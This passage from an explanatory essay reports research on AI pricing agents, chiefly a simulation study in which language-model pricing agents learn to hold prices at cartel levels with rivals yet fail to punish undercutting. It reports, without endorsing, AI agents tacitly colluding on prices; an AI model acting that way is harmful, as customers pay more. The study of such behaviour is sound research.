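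The agents in Project Swap didn't know their own clients especially well either. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent would probably need much more information to predict how a stranger on the other side would respond to months of rewards and punishments.

### Pricing software and rivals that adapt

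Pricing is a more natural setting for extortion than selling a bicycle, because firms change their prices often and respond to each other for years. A firm that keeps its price high is cooperating with its rivals, and a firm that undercuts them is defecting. (Customers lose when the firms cooperate.)

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in simulated markets with one rival. They then copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other firm's response with what it had done in the original. What a model had learned depended heavily on the rival it had practised against:

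| Rival in training | What the model learned | Response when another firm cuts its price by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | Almost none |
| A firm that copies its last price | To keep its price high | None |
| A firm that keeps undercutting | To match price cuts | A full match |

The model that trained against a rival that copied it learned that cutting its price doesn't pay, but it never learned to punish a firm that undercut it, so such a firm would profit every time. When Tran and Yu paired this model with a copy of itself, the two earned as much as a cartel, so nobody could have found the weakness by looking at their profits.

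The model that practised against an undercutting rival was harder to exploit, but a 10% price cut against it lost money for the other firm in only four of nine training runs. A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and paid for itself, but no model learned this, because the models hardly ever tried one. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, but in most runs they did so only in situations like those where they had been forced to.

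Untrained models did little better. Nine language models set prices from written instructions alone, and only one of them punished a rival's price cut. Most of those that wrote about starting a price war never started one.

These were simulations, mostly with small models, and real pricing software may behave differently. But they give reason to doubt that the side with the AI always has the advantage. An agent trained only against partners who reciprocate can be as easy to exploit as a trusting person, and a rival would soon discover this by testing it with a few price cuts.
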